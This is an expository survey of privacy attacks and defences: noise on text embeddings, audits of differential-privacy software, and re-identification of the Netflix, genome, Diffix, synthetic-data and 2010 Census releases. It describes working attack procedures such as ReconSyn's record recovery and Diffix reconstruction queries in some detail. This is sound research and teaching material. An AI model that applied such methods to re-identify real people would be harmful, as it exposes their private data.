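At ε = 10, the probability of an output can differ by a factor of at most 2.7 between two notes whose vectors are 0.1 apart, and by a factor of up to 22,000 between notes whose vectors are 1 apart. An attacker may learn what a note is broadly about but has more trouble with the details. This suits a company that wants to hide which restaurant a customer asked about but doesn't mind revealing that it was a restaurant. In a hospital, even the broad subject, such as cancer or addiction, may need to stay secret.

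The usual method draws a noise vector z with probability density proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), which gives the noise an average length of d/ε, where d is the number of coordinates. For 768 coordinates and ε = 10, that is about 77. Tsai and colleagues found that vectors released at ε = 10 were still useful, which would be impossible for vectors of length 1 with that much noise. Their experiments must have scaled the vectors or the noise differently, so their values of ε can be used to compare defences but not to work out how strong the privacy guarantee is.

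**Concept-aware noise** is their own proposal, called SPARSE. The publisher names a concept to protect, such as symptoms, and collects sentences that mention it. SPARSE removes the relevant words from a copy of each sentence, then trains a classifier to tell the originals from the copies using as few embedding coordinates as possible. It adds most of the noise to those coordinates.

SPARSE satisfies metric privacy under a distance that gives less weight to changes in the protected coordinates and more to changes in the others. Tsai and colleagues show that this guarantee matches the ordinary one up to a constant factor, but the constant can be very large. In their settings, a coordinate that the classifier ignores can receive as little as a thousandth of the ordinary noise. If that coordinate reveals the concept, an attacker can read it almost directly. Facts that the publisher didn't specify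 also get less protection. When SPARSE protected particular city names, an attack recovered those names 70% less often than before, but unrelated words only 15% less often.

On clinical notes from MIMIC-III at ε = 10, Vec2Text's recovery rate for disease names fell from 70% to 18% with SPARSE and to 23% with ordinary metric noise. SPARSE also reduced the recovery rate for the patient's sex from 88% to 28%. The 28% figure shows a problem with the measure, because guessing without the vectors would be right about half the time. The low score means that the attack wrote poor text, and the vectors may still reveal the patient's sex.

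The choice of attack also affects how effective a defence appears. Without noise, Vec2Text recovered 60% of the sensitive words in a set of general sentences, and a simple classifier that predicts which words are present recovered 53%. With SPARSE at ε = 5, Vec2Text recovered 4% and the classifier 18%, so a test with Vec2Text alone would have missed most of the remaining leak.

*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) uses **learned perturbations**, training a network to choose a shift for each vector. The training rewards shifts that are small, bring the vector closer to the centre of a cluster of similar vectors, and make a separate classifier less likely to detect personal information. The paper proves that every vector moves by exactly the distance the publisher chooses. This limits the damage to the vector but not what an attacker can learn from it, so it is not a privacy guarantee.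 In the main test, the distance was 2.5, about the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1.

Like NeuraCrypt, TextCrafter relies on the attacker not having its network. An attacker who could submit texts and see the shifted vectors could train an inversion model on the pairs. Tang and colleagues criticise plain Gaussian noise because adaptive attackers can filter it out, but they tested their own defence only against Vec2Text.

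The next table compares the defences. The two middle rows use STS12, which tests how well vectors reflect people's judgments of sentence similarity. The rows for TextCrafter and local DP use SST-2, where a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative.

| Defence | Guarantee | Utility, with and without the defence | Adaptive attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | ρ = 20,000 for vectors of length 1 | Search almost unchanged | Yes, and DAEI recovered much of the text |
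| Metric noise, ε = 10 | Weaker for less similar notes | 61 and 74 | None reported, only existing attacks |
| SPARSE, ε = 10 | The same, with an altered distance | 65 and 74 | None reported, only existing attacks |
| TextCrafter | Only the length of the shift | 79% and 98.5% | No, only Vec2Text |
| Local DP, ε = 4 | Full DP for each vector | 52.5% and 98.5% | Not needed, since the guarantee covers every attack |

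The last row confirms the arithmetic for single vectors. Tossing a coin would get 50% on the same task.

**Fisher information** measures how sharply the distribution of the released vector changes when the input changes slightly. In 2023 Kiwan Maeng and colleagues used it to calculate a minimum average error for anyone trying to reconstruct the input. This bound is weaker than a full privacy guarantee but stronger evidence of protection than a list of failed attacks. It also covers adaptive attacks if its assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are correct. The method doesn't introduce a new kind of noise, so utility depends on the chosen noise level.

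DAEI shows why those assumptions matter. The simplest form of the bound applies to unbiased attackers, whose guesses are correct on average whatever the true input is. For estimating a clean embedding from a noisy one, it gives a minimum squared error of dσ², or 0.077 at σ = 0.01. DAEI's denoiser got 24–29% below this minimum because it is biased. It has learned where real embeddings tend to lie and moves its estimates in that direction. Maeng and colleagues have a version of the bound with an extra term for such knowledge, but the publisher has to estimate that term and may underestimate what the attacker knows. The bound also concerns average numerical error, which can be misleading for text. DAEI reached a token F1 of 77 on GTR from vectors that still contained most of their noise.

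## Audits of software that claims differential privacy

A proof of differential privacy applies to an algorithm that uses exact real numbers and draws its batches in a specified way. The program that implements it may add too little noise, round its numbers or form its batches differently. It will still report the intended ε, because training software usually calculates ε from the settings (the noise level, batch size and number of steps) and not from what the run did.

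Privacy auditing tests the program itself. An auditor attacks the program and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success rate.

### From error rates to a limit on ε

The auditor picks a dataset and one extra record, called a canary, that should be easy to detect, such as an image with the wrong label. The auditor then trains many models with the canary and many without it, and runs membership inference on each. If a model's error on the canary is below some threshold, the auditor guesses that the canary was in the training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the auditor guesses this for models trained with the canary, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often for models trained without it. By the definition of (ε, δ)-DP, TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ, so

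ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) trained 100,000 models with a canary and 100,000 without. They guessed that the canary was present for 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second. With δ = 10⁻⁵, these rates give an estimated lower bound on ε of ln((0.04922 − 10⁻⁵)/0.00174), or about 3.3.

Part of that figure could be due to chance. For example, an auditor who got one true positive and no false positives would calculate an infinite ε. Auditors therefore use confidence intervals, replacing the TPR with its lowest plausible value given the counts and the FPR with its highest. Here those values are 4.491% and 0.274%, which reduce the lower bound on ε to about 2.8. The chance that sampling error has made this bound too high is below one in ten billion.

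### A batch size counted twice

The program's developers had claimed ε = 0.21. At that ε, an auditor with 174 false positives should get at most about 216 true positives, but this audit got 4,922.

The program implemented Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that Timothy Stevens and colleagues published in 2022. It classified MNIST digits with 98.9% accuracy, and its claimed privacy budget was 30 times smaller than the state of the art. The canary was a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The rest of the data was the ordinary MNIST training set, so the failure did not depend on an artificial dataset.

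Tramèr and colleagues then found the bug. The method limits each example's influence by clipping the error signal that passes back through the network. The program averaged the error over a batch of 4,096 images, so each example's signal had already been divided by 4,096 when the program clipped it. It then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again when it calculated the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers confirmed the mistake and began increasing the noise. With the right amount, the model was much less accurate.

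Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar bugs. They estimated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claimed budget with 99% confidence.

### Noise with missing values

A program can also violate differential privacy when its noise has the right size. If a hospital adds a random number to a count, but that number is always even, anyone can tell from the result whether the true count is odd or even, however large the noise is.

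Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found a subtler version of this problem in all four general-purpose DP systems then available to the public. These systems used Laplace noise, the standard choice for pure ε-DP, whose probability falls off exponentially on either side of zero. It is usually generated by taking the logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1. Computers can store only certain decimals, called floating-point numbers, and the logarithm produces some of them several times and skips others. The possible outputs are the true count plus each available noise value. The outputs possible for a count of 100 overlap only partly with those for 101, so the last digits of an answer can rule out one of the counts.

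Adding more noise hardly helps. With noise of scale one million, which should give ε = 10⁻⁶, a single answer still let an attacker rule out one of two neighbouring counts almost 40% of the time. Mironov used this flaw to attack PINQ, one of the four systems, by repeatedly asking how many records began with given characters. The attack recovered a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total nominal privacy budget below 10⁻⁶.

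Mironov proved that the problem can be solved by capping the true answer, adding the noise, and rounding the result to a multiple of roughly the noise scale. This rounding adds an error smaller than that scale. Rounding only the noise before adding it does not work, because two true answers may differ by less than the rounding step.

Gaussian noise generated with floating-point numbers has the same weakness. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) attacked it successfully in *Are We There Yet?*, including in deep learning models trained with differential privacy. They also found that programs that avoid floating-point noise by drawing whole numbers can leak information through the time they take to draw them.

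*Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes another attack, which worked on three DP libraries. A small noise value keeps all its digits when added to 0 but loses the last few to rounding when added to 1, so an answer that still has those digits cannot have come from 1. According to slides from a 2023 USENIX conference, OpenDP had fixed the flaw, Diffprivlib had a remedy only for Laplace noise, and the developers of SmartNoise Core had abandoned the project.

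Rounding can also make the sensitivity larger than the value used in the proof. Mironov gives the example of a program that starts with 2³⁰ and subtracts 2⁻²³ about a billion times, which lowers the total by 128. If one person's data raises the starting number by 1, the computer stores the running total more coarsely, and every subtraction rounds back to the starting value. A change of 1 in one record therefore changes the computed sum by 129. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) reports that every library it examined underestimated the sensitivity of such sums. The hospital's average of 10,000 embeddings also starts with a sum, so it needs a library that has dealt with both problems.

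### Shuffled batches

For an encoder trained with DP-SGD, the stated ε also depends on how the program chooses its batches. The analysis by Abadi and colleagues assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record has the same small chance of entering each batch, independently of the others. Most programs instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size. Shuffling avoids fetching records at random from a large dataset, and fixed batch sizes suit the hardware. Developers commonly report the ε for Poisson sampling anyway, because nobody knows how to calculate a tight guarantee for shuffling.

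Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that ε can be much larger with shuffling than with Poisson sampling. For one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with δ = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling, almost the same as without shuffling. At σ = 1.3, the figures are 0.031 and 0.26.

Shuffling gives less protection than Poisson sampling because the batches are not independent. When the target's record enters a batch of fixed size, it takes a place that another record would have filled. An attacker who knows the other records can look for a batch with an unusual total to learn where the target may be. With Poisson sampling, the target's presence does not affect which other records are in the batch.

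Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, checked 101 combinations of settings from two published papers on private image classifiers and language models. In about two thirds of them, the audited lower bound on ε was substantially above the ε for Poisson sampling. The largest gap was for MNLI, a language task, where the stated ε was 3.00 and the audited lower bound was 12.73. For an image classifier trained on Places-365, the stated ε was 7.53 and the lower bound was 13.54. These audits used a simplified form of training with the most revealing data possible, so the published models probably leak less about real people. But a DP guarantee has to hold for any data, so the stated ε is not valid at those settings.

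The gap also appeared in real networks. For a small image classifier with a stated ε of 1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

Small programming differences can make the leak worse. Some programs split the data into batches and then shuffle the batches, so the same records always stay together. At a stated ε of 0.1, this raised the audited limit to 1.00. In a search of public code on GitHub, about 2.6% of the relevant files used this order, although that code was for training without privacy.

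*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still treats shuffling as the normal practice. A hospital that has to shuffle can report the ε for batches in a fixed order, because Chua and colleagues show that shuffling never gives less protection than a fixed order. This ε will be valid but may be much larger.

### Audits that need one training run

Training thousands of models is feasible for handwritten digits but not for a large encoder. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model and scores every canary. The auditor then guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

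Each coin flip is a yes/no secret with even odds, so if training is ε-differentially private with ε = 4, each guess is right with probability at most 98.2%. An auditor who made 10,000 guesses and got 98.2% right could conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 3.87.

In practice, audits fall further short of the proved budget. Steinke and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 classifiers with 5,000 canaries. They could see the weights at every training step and insert artificial gradients. For proved budgets of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

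Much of the shortfall comes from δ. The theorem behind the audit has to allow for a program that occasionally reveals many canaries at once, which in practice multiplies the effect of δ by a hundred or more. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues obtained higher limits by testing against the whole trade-off curve for Gaussian noise instead of a single pair (ε, δ). *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the canaries' scores without first turning them into yes/no guesses. Auditors who see only the finished model do worse, and *UniAud* (2025) attributes part of this to dependencies between the canaries.

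*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes a way to audit a model after its release. The auditor compares records that were in the training data with records that were not. The records were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the auditor has to correct for other differences between them, as in an observational medical study.

#### Choosing the best threshold afterwards

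Many published lower limits on privacy loss are too high for their stated confidence level. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that auditors often try many thresholds, or many numbers of guesses, and report whichever gives the highest limit. This favours choices that did well by chance. In 10,000 simulated audits of a correct Gaussian mechanism, the reported limit exceeded the true value up to 19.4% of the time, when it should have done so at most 5% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their threshold on 2,000 other models, which they then discarded.

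Dorseuil and colleagues repeated and corrected several audits. The table includes two audits that require training many models. In the one by Milad Nasr and colleagues, the auditor sees every training step. In the one by Tudor Cebere and colleagues, the auditor sees only the initial and final weights but can insert gradients. Each cell gives the average limit as originally calculated, then as corrected.

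| Audit | Proved ε = 1 | Proved ε = 4 | Proved ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, Steinke and colleagues | 0.55 / 0.34 | 2.04 / 1.65 | 3.57 / 3.09 |
| One run, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 0.70 / 0.41 | 2.69 / 2.13 | 5.18 / 4.39 |
| Many runs, Nasr and colleagues | 0.54 / 0.01 | 3.11 / 1.84 | 6.83 / 5.38 |
| Many runs, Cebere and colleagues | 0.72 / 0.49 | 3.31 / 3.01 | 7.11 / 6.56 |

The corrections are cautious, so limits somewhat above the second figures may also be valid. The audits of shuffled training also picked the best threshold afterwards. However, where Chua and colleagues had calculated how much shuffling must leak, the audit results matched the calculation without exceeding it.

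### Why a low audited ε is not a guarantee

If an audit finds a valid lower limit on ε that is above the claimed ε, the claim is false at the stated confidence. A lower limit below the claimed ε doesn't show that the program is safe, because another canary or a better attack might have found more leakage. The reconstruction experiments on correctly trained models have the same weakness.

In Annamalai and colleagues' tests of shuffled training, an auditor who could insert only the target's own gradient measured less than the stated ε in every setting, even though a stronger auditor found clear violations in the same kind of training. Floating-point leaks are even easier to miss, because an auditor who scores models by their error on a canary never looks at the last digits of the weights. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that tests based only on inputs and outputs are too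 limited for complex DP software, and proposes that auditors also look inside the program.

An audit's lower bound on ε can be well below the true value. Steinke and colleagues simulated 100,000 secret bits, each released with Gaussian noise that gives exactly ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their best audit got 1,439 of 1,510 guesses right, which implies only that ε is at least 2.675.

Suppose a developer offers the hospital an encoder with a proved ε of 8 and an audited ε of 0.5. The hospital can't use 0.5 in the bounds on reconstruction or add it to the budgets of other releases, because those calculations require an upper limit on the leakage and the audit gives a lower limit.

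The proof assumes an attacker who sees every training step, so its ε may be too pessimistic for a typical run if the hospital publishes only the final weights. But Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro audited models using only the final result, after choosing the worst possible starting weights. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated that audit with a valid threshold, the lower limit on ε averaged 8.06, against a proved 10. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded encoder lets somebody else choose its starting weights, so it should rely on the proved ε.

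## Attacks on published datasets and query systems

Most organisations that publish personal data never state an ε, so an auditor has no number to test. They remove the names, publish only averages, add a little noise or run a test of their own, and treat the result as anonymous. Each of the best-known attacks on such releases disproved a particular reason for thinking the data was safe.

### Film ratings without names

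In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a $1 million prize for improving its film recommendations. It gave contestants about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers. Netflix said on its website that the data contained nothing private because it had removed all identifying information. It also said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings and dates probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because it had released less than a tenth of its data and altered some of it.

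Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that an attacker can find a person's record in a file of film ratings by knowing a few films the person has rated and roughly when, perhaps from a conversation at work. The attacker scores every record by how well its ratings and dates for those films match, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. If the best score is at least 1.5 standard deviations ahead of the second best, the attacker accepts that record. Otherwise the attacker concludes that the target isn't in the file. When the experimenters deleted the target's record, the attacker usually concluded correctly that it was missing, so releasing only a sample of the records did little to protect the people in the sample.

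Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to single out 68% of subscribers. Eight ratings singled out 99%, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Without dates, eight films outside the 500 most rated singled out 84%, again with two of the eight wrong.

The method works well because each subscriber rated only a tiny fraction of the films, and very few subscribers have a close match in the file. Altering a few ratings doesn't change that. Netflix also seems to have altered very little. Narayanan and Shmatikov found two acquaintances in the file and compared their records with their rating histories on Netflix's website. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other. Much heavier alterations would have made the data useless for the contest.

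These percentages assume that the attacker already has the ratings. To see whether an attacker could get them, Narayanan and Shmatikov looked at the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, often under their real names. They used only a few dozen profiles, to comply with the site's terms, and matched two of them to records in the dataset. For those two profiles, the best record scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best, while for nearly all the others the gap was at most 2. One of the matched records included ratings of political, religious and gay-themed films, from which a reader could guess at views the person had not revealed on IMDb. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and the sample was too small to estimate how many IMDb users an attacker could find.

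Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission, but contestants already had copies of the first dataset.

The hospital's file of embeddings also has one detailed row per record, so a recipient who can run the encoder could search it in a similar way, using a rough guess at a patient's note.

### Averages over many genomes

Genome studies compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of markers, places where people commonly differ. Until 2008, many studies openly published how common each variant was in each group. Geneticists assumed that nobody could identify individual participants from these averages.

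Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, developed a forensic method for telling whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixture from many people. At each marker, they checked whether the suspect's DNA was closer to the mixture's average or to that of a reference population, then added up the differences. One marker provides almost no information, but half a million together can show whether the suspect's DNA is present. In laboratory mixtures of DNA from 41 to 231 people, the method found every contributor without a false alarm, including people who had supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In simulations, it worked for mixtures of 1,000 people. A parent's DNA could also reveal that a son or daughter was in the mixture.

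The same calculation works on published averages, as the tracing theorems suggest. The attacker needs the target's genome data and averages for a similar population. If the target is in the group with the disease, the attacker learns a diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded within days by moving such averages to controlled access, where researchers have to apply to see them. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, also added restrictions.

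A year later, Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Needles in the Haystack* that nobody had tried the method on people in neither the mixture nor the reference group. They ran that test with data from a breast cancer study, using 1,045 patients and 1,042 healthy women as the two groups. They set the threshold to wrongly flag, in theory, 5% of outsiders as belonging to one of the groups.

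| People flagged as members | 481,382 markers | 50,000 markers |
|---|---|---|
| Real members | 99.8% | 96.3% |
| Outsiders from the same study | 69% | 21% |
| Other Americans of European descent | 94.5% | 54.5% |
| Yoruba people | 100% | 95.6% |

The false alarms occur because markers close together on the genome are correlated, so they provide less evidence than the formula assumes, and because slight differences in ancestry add up over so many markers. At the best rates in the table, an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone took part would raise that estimate to about 1 in 220.

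The method is much more useful to an attacker who already knows that a woman took part. It placed 2,083 of the 2,087 members in the correct group, so it would almost always show whether she had cancer. Participants may well mention a study to friends without wanting to reveal a diagnosis.

Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, devised a better test, which kept false alarms close to 5% in simulations. They showed that its power depends on the number of independent markers divided by the number of people in the average. At a ratio of about 6, the test detects 80% of members with a 5% false alarm rate, and at about 50 it detects 99% with a false alarm rate of one in a million. The human genome has about 50,000 independent common markers, so the test can meet the first standard for groups of up to about 8,000 people and the second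 for groups of up to about 1,000. Both limits halve if the attacker's reference sample is no larger than the group.

Large studies are therefore much safer than small ones. *Sharing extended summary data from contemporary genetics studies* argued this in 2017 and criticised the restrictions for discouraging researchers from sharing results. In November 2018, NIH restored open access to the averages from most of its studies. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, wrote that other researchers had kept publishing such averages for ten years, and that NIH knew of nobody who had been matched to a study except in research meant to show it was possible. Studies of isolated populations or stigmatised conditions can stay under controlled access. Institutions had six months to request this for older studies, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy* (2018).

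A draft NIH policy (2025) keeps that distinction. It would require controlled access for individual genomic data unless participants had agreed to open sharing, but it mentions that summary results typically shouldn't need controlled access. The public could comment until March 2026.

### A query system with unlimited questions

Diffix, a product of the German company Aircloak, sits between an analyst and a database and adds noise to each answer. Aircloak promised unlimited queries with very little error. It advertised Diffix as compliant with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and reported that the French regulator had evaluated it favourably.

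Diffix added Gaussian noise to its answers, but the noise did not satisfy differential privacy. Each condition in a query added a layer of noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise values depended on the wording of the query and the data it selected. Diffix also suppressed small counts and banned many operations that an analyst might use to rephrase a question and average the answers.

From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, used the theorems about random subset counts. Describing a random subset normally takes many conditions, each of which would have added noise, so they calculated the subsets from the clients' identification numbers. A typical query multiplied each number by a prime, raised the product to a power such as 0.7, and counted the clients for whom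 a certain digit of the result was even. These digits look random, and the whole calculation counted as only one condition.

Cohen and Nissim attacked Diffix using a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank, trying to learn which loans had a particular status. They made 3,500 queries for each of four ranges of client numbers, which contained 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans. Diffix's noise had a standard deviation of 4, less than half the square root of the number of loans in each range. Cohen and Nissim then ran the linear program of Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, which looks for the data that best fits all the noisy answers, and recovered the status of every loan in all four ranges.

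Under differential privacy, each count with this much noise would add ρ = 1/32 to the total privacy loss, so 3,500 counts would add about 109. Diffix did not track this total. A limit on queries would have helped, but the product's selling point was that it allowed unlimited queries. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, the attack needed about 1,150 queries to get 95% of the values right.

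The attackers had to know all the client numbers in advance, and the bounty rules let them take these from the dataset. They later simulated an attack that finds the numbers first. In a range of 100 possible numbers, it identified 11 of the 12 in use and made no false identifications.

Aircloak restricted the functions that analysts could use in queries and announced that it had fixed the problem. This blocks one way of specifying random subsets, but the theorems apply to any sufficiently varied set of accurate answers. A separate 2018 attack by other researchers targeted the noise itself, which could reveal information because it depended on the data. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti and Rocher (2019) objected that Aircloak's planned patch, which would drop some conditions from queries, left the core vulnerability in place and might create a new one. In a second bounty programme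 in 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman carried out another reconstruction attack. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* reports that Aircloak has since dealt with the vulnerabilities found in both programmes, and praises the company for inviting attacks.

According to *Diffix Elm* (2022), a later version went further by no longer letting analysts specify which people a count includes. The same document still discusses an attack on tables with randomly assigned text identifiers, in which the attacker knows all the identifiers.

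### Synthetic records that pass a similarity test

Some companies offer to replace a dataset with synthetic data. They train a generative model on the real records and publish records it generates. Like embeddings and weights, these synthetic records are learned from private data. If the model was trained with differential privacy, the post-processing property extends the privacy guarantee to everything it generates. Otherwise, the model may have memorised some of the real records and could reproduce them.

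Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined twelve synthetic data companies. Almost all claimed to comply with privacy laws, and five did not offer differential privacy. Many relied on similarity tests, which synthetic records pass if they are no closer to the training records than a set of real records held out of training is. One test compares the share of exact copies, and two compare distances to the nearest records. One company called data that passed all three "truly anonymous".

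Passing these tests is weak evidence that a file protects privacy. If the company published the held-out records themselves, the file would pass every test, because its records would be exactly as close to the training data as the held-out records are. Yet the company would have published half of its customers' data. The tests also measure only averages or the closest 5% of records, so a file can pass while containing near-copies of a few unusual people's records.

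The test results can leak even more than the synthetic data. Ganev and De Cristofaro assumed an attacker who can generate synthetic data, add records to it and see the scores whenever the data passes, as some companies allow. The attacker runs the test twice, once with a person's record added. If the number of exact copies goes up, that person was in the training data. The attack took under a second and was always right. Earlier attacks didn't use the scores, but they typically needed similar data and knowledge of how the model was trained. They took up to 124 hours and often did little better than guessing.

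A second attack, ReconSyn, recovers records that the attacker doesn't have. It focuses on outliers, the unusual people whom a leak may harm most. The attacker generates data, picks out rare-looking records and gets the distance from each to the nearest real record. The test reports only overall figures, but the attacker can work out one record's distance by submitting it with 100 copies of another record whose distance is known. The attacker then changes one column at a time, keeping changes that reduce the distance, until it reaches zero.

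The ReconSyn attack recovered 78–100% of the outliers from models trained on public datasets. On a small dataset, it still recovered over 95% when the model had been trained with ε = 0.1, because the privacy guarantee does not cover the similarity test, which compares the model's output with the real records and adds no noise. The attack recovered about 79% of the training records even when the model picked values at random for each column. That model had learned almost nothing, so the information must have come from the test.

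An attacker with one synthetic file and one set of scores did much worse. This attacker found 8–17% of the outliers on the small dataset, where most of the guesses were wrong, and none on the larger datasets. A hospital that publishes a single file and keeps the test private would avoid ReconSyn, but it would still have no guarantee about what the file contains.

Ganev worked for a competing synthetic data company at the time, and neither researcher attacked a live product. They gave the two main companies that used these tests 90 days to respond. One stopped offering its similarity filters alongside private training. The other changed its marketing and began to offer differential privacy alongside its tests. Offering both does not stop ReconSyn if customers can still see the test scores. Adding noise to the scores would help, but each test would then use up some of the privacy budget, and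 the company could no longer promise unlimited data.

### What a record of failures can show

One successful attack is enough to refute a general claim, such as that averages hide participants or that data passing a similarity test is anonymous. It can also matter legally, because the GDPR considers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. A company could therefore dismiss a theorem showing that an attack is possible as unrealistic. Cohen and Nissim attacked a commercial system partly to make such a dismissal harder to defend.

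Counting these published attacks probably exaggerates the share of releases that a competent attacker could break, because researchers choose targets that look weak and rarely publish failed attacks. Aircloak reported that only two teams succeeded in its first bounty programme, but that result is hard to interpret without knowing how many teams tried and how hard.

Reports of actual harm are biased in the other direction, because an insurer that matched a customer to a genome study would have strong reason to keep quiet, and the customer might never find out. NIH's statement that it knows of no such case is some evidence that the attack is uncommon, but much weaker evidence than if it had searched for misuse and found none.

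The success rates of published attacks can't be carried over to other releases. The 99% for Netflix applies to an attacker who already has eight ratings, and ReconSyn's figures apply to one who can query the test thousands of times. To estimate how often releases fail, someone would have to pick them at random, attack each one with the same effort and publish every result. An organisation can at least attack its own releases, as the US Census Bureau did, and check which guesses are right because it has the original records.

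## The US Census Bureau's attack on its own data and the 2026 ban on noise

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census of 308,745,538 people. The law requires it to keep individual answers confidential. Its researchers later attacked these statistics using only published data, then checked the results against the confidential answers. They concluded that the protection of the 2010 answers had failed, and the Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Critics disputed both the conclusion and the switch to differential privacy. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise from all the Bureau's new statistical products.

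### Swapped households and exact counts

The Bureau protected the 2010 tables by swapping, which meant exchanging the locations of some households with those of households elsewhere. It concentrated on people who stood out among their neighbours. It then published exact counts from the swapped file for areas as small as a census block. About 6.2 million blocks had residents, and some had only one resident.

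After swapping, 96% of records still matched the original answers on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, 74% of records matched.

The Bureau was much stricter about publishing individual records than tables. It released only a 10% sample, altered or blurred some values, and gave no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. Statistical agencies had long assumed that tables were safer because a table shows only how many people share a few characteristics, while a record shows one person's age, sex and race together.

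*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an outsider could turn the Bureau's tables back into individual records. If so, the Bureau had in effect published a record for every resident, including their exact block, which its own rules prohibited.

### Turning the tables back into records

The attack used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. These 34 cover sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity for blocks and for census tracts, which each contain many blocks.

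At block level, these tables distinguish two sexes, 38 age groups, 63 racial categories and two ethnicities, which makes 9,576 possible kinds of resident. The attacker doesn't know how many residents of each kind a block has, but each published number gives an equation, because it is the sum of some of these unknown counts. For example, if a table shows three women aged 55 to 59, the counts for all kinds of women in that age group must add up to three. Commercial optimisation software can find a set of non-negative whole numbers that satisfies all the equations.

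Two of the block tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of the 38 age groups. The attacker can therefore write out one row per resident with the right sex and age group, and only has to work out race and ethnicity.

One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show that four were White, twelve were Black and none was Hispanic. Another table gives the sex and age range of the four White residents: one man aged 67 to 69, one woman aged 55 to 59 and two women aged 70 to 74. Only one man in the block was aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knows his name, address and age can look up his race in the rebuilt records.

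#### How an attacker can tell that the records are right

Several sets of records might produce the same tables, in which case the attacker wouldn't know which set was real. Abowd and colleagues therefore had the software search for the two solutions that differ the most. If those two are identical, there is only one solution and it must match the swapped file. An attacker can run this check without any confidential data.

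The reconstruction had only one solution for 70% of populated blocks, which had 97 million residents. In the other blocks, the solutions differed only in race and ethnicity, or in exact age within an age group. Ignoring exact age, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records nationwide could differ from the swapped file.

Publishing more tables leaves fewer possible solutions. With 32 of the 34 sets of tables, blocks with 82.9 million residents had a single solution. The last two sets, which gave more detail on race, added another 14.3 million people. The attack used about 5 billion of the 150 billion published statistics, so an attacker who used more of them would probably narrow the possible solutions further.

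Dinur and Nissim's theorem had predicted this kind of reconstruction, and Abowd and colleagues call their attack the first demonstration by a national statistical agency that it is feasible at scale. However, the attack rebuilds the swapped file, not the original answers. About 92% of the rebuilt records matched the original answers when age was grouped, but only 47% matched on exact age.

### From records to named people

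Rebuilt records don't include names, so re-identification is a separate step. The attacker matches the records to a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, then adds the race and ethnicity from each matching record to the list.

Abowd and colleagues tried this with two lists. The first combined data that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010, and only 37% of its entries agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age group. The second came from the census answers, with race and ethnicity removed, to imitate an attacker with very accurate information.

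Using the commercial list, the attacker assigned a race and ethnicity to 166 million people, and 68 million of the assignments (41%) were correct. With the accurate list, 208.5 million of 267.8 million (78%) were correct.

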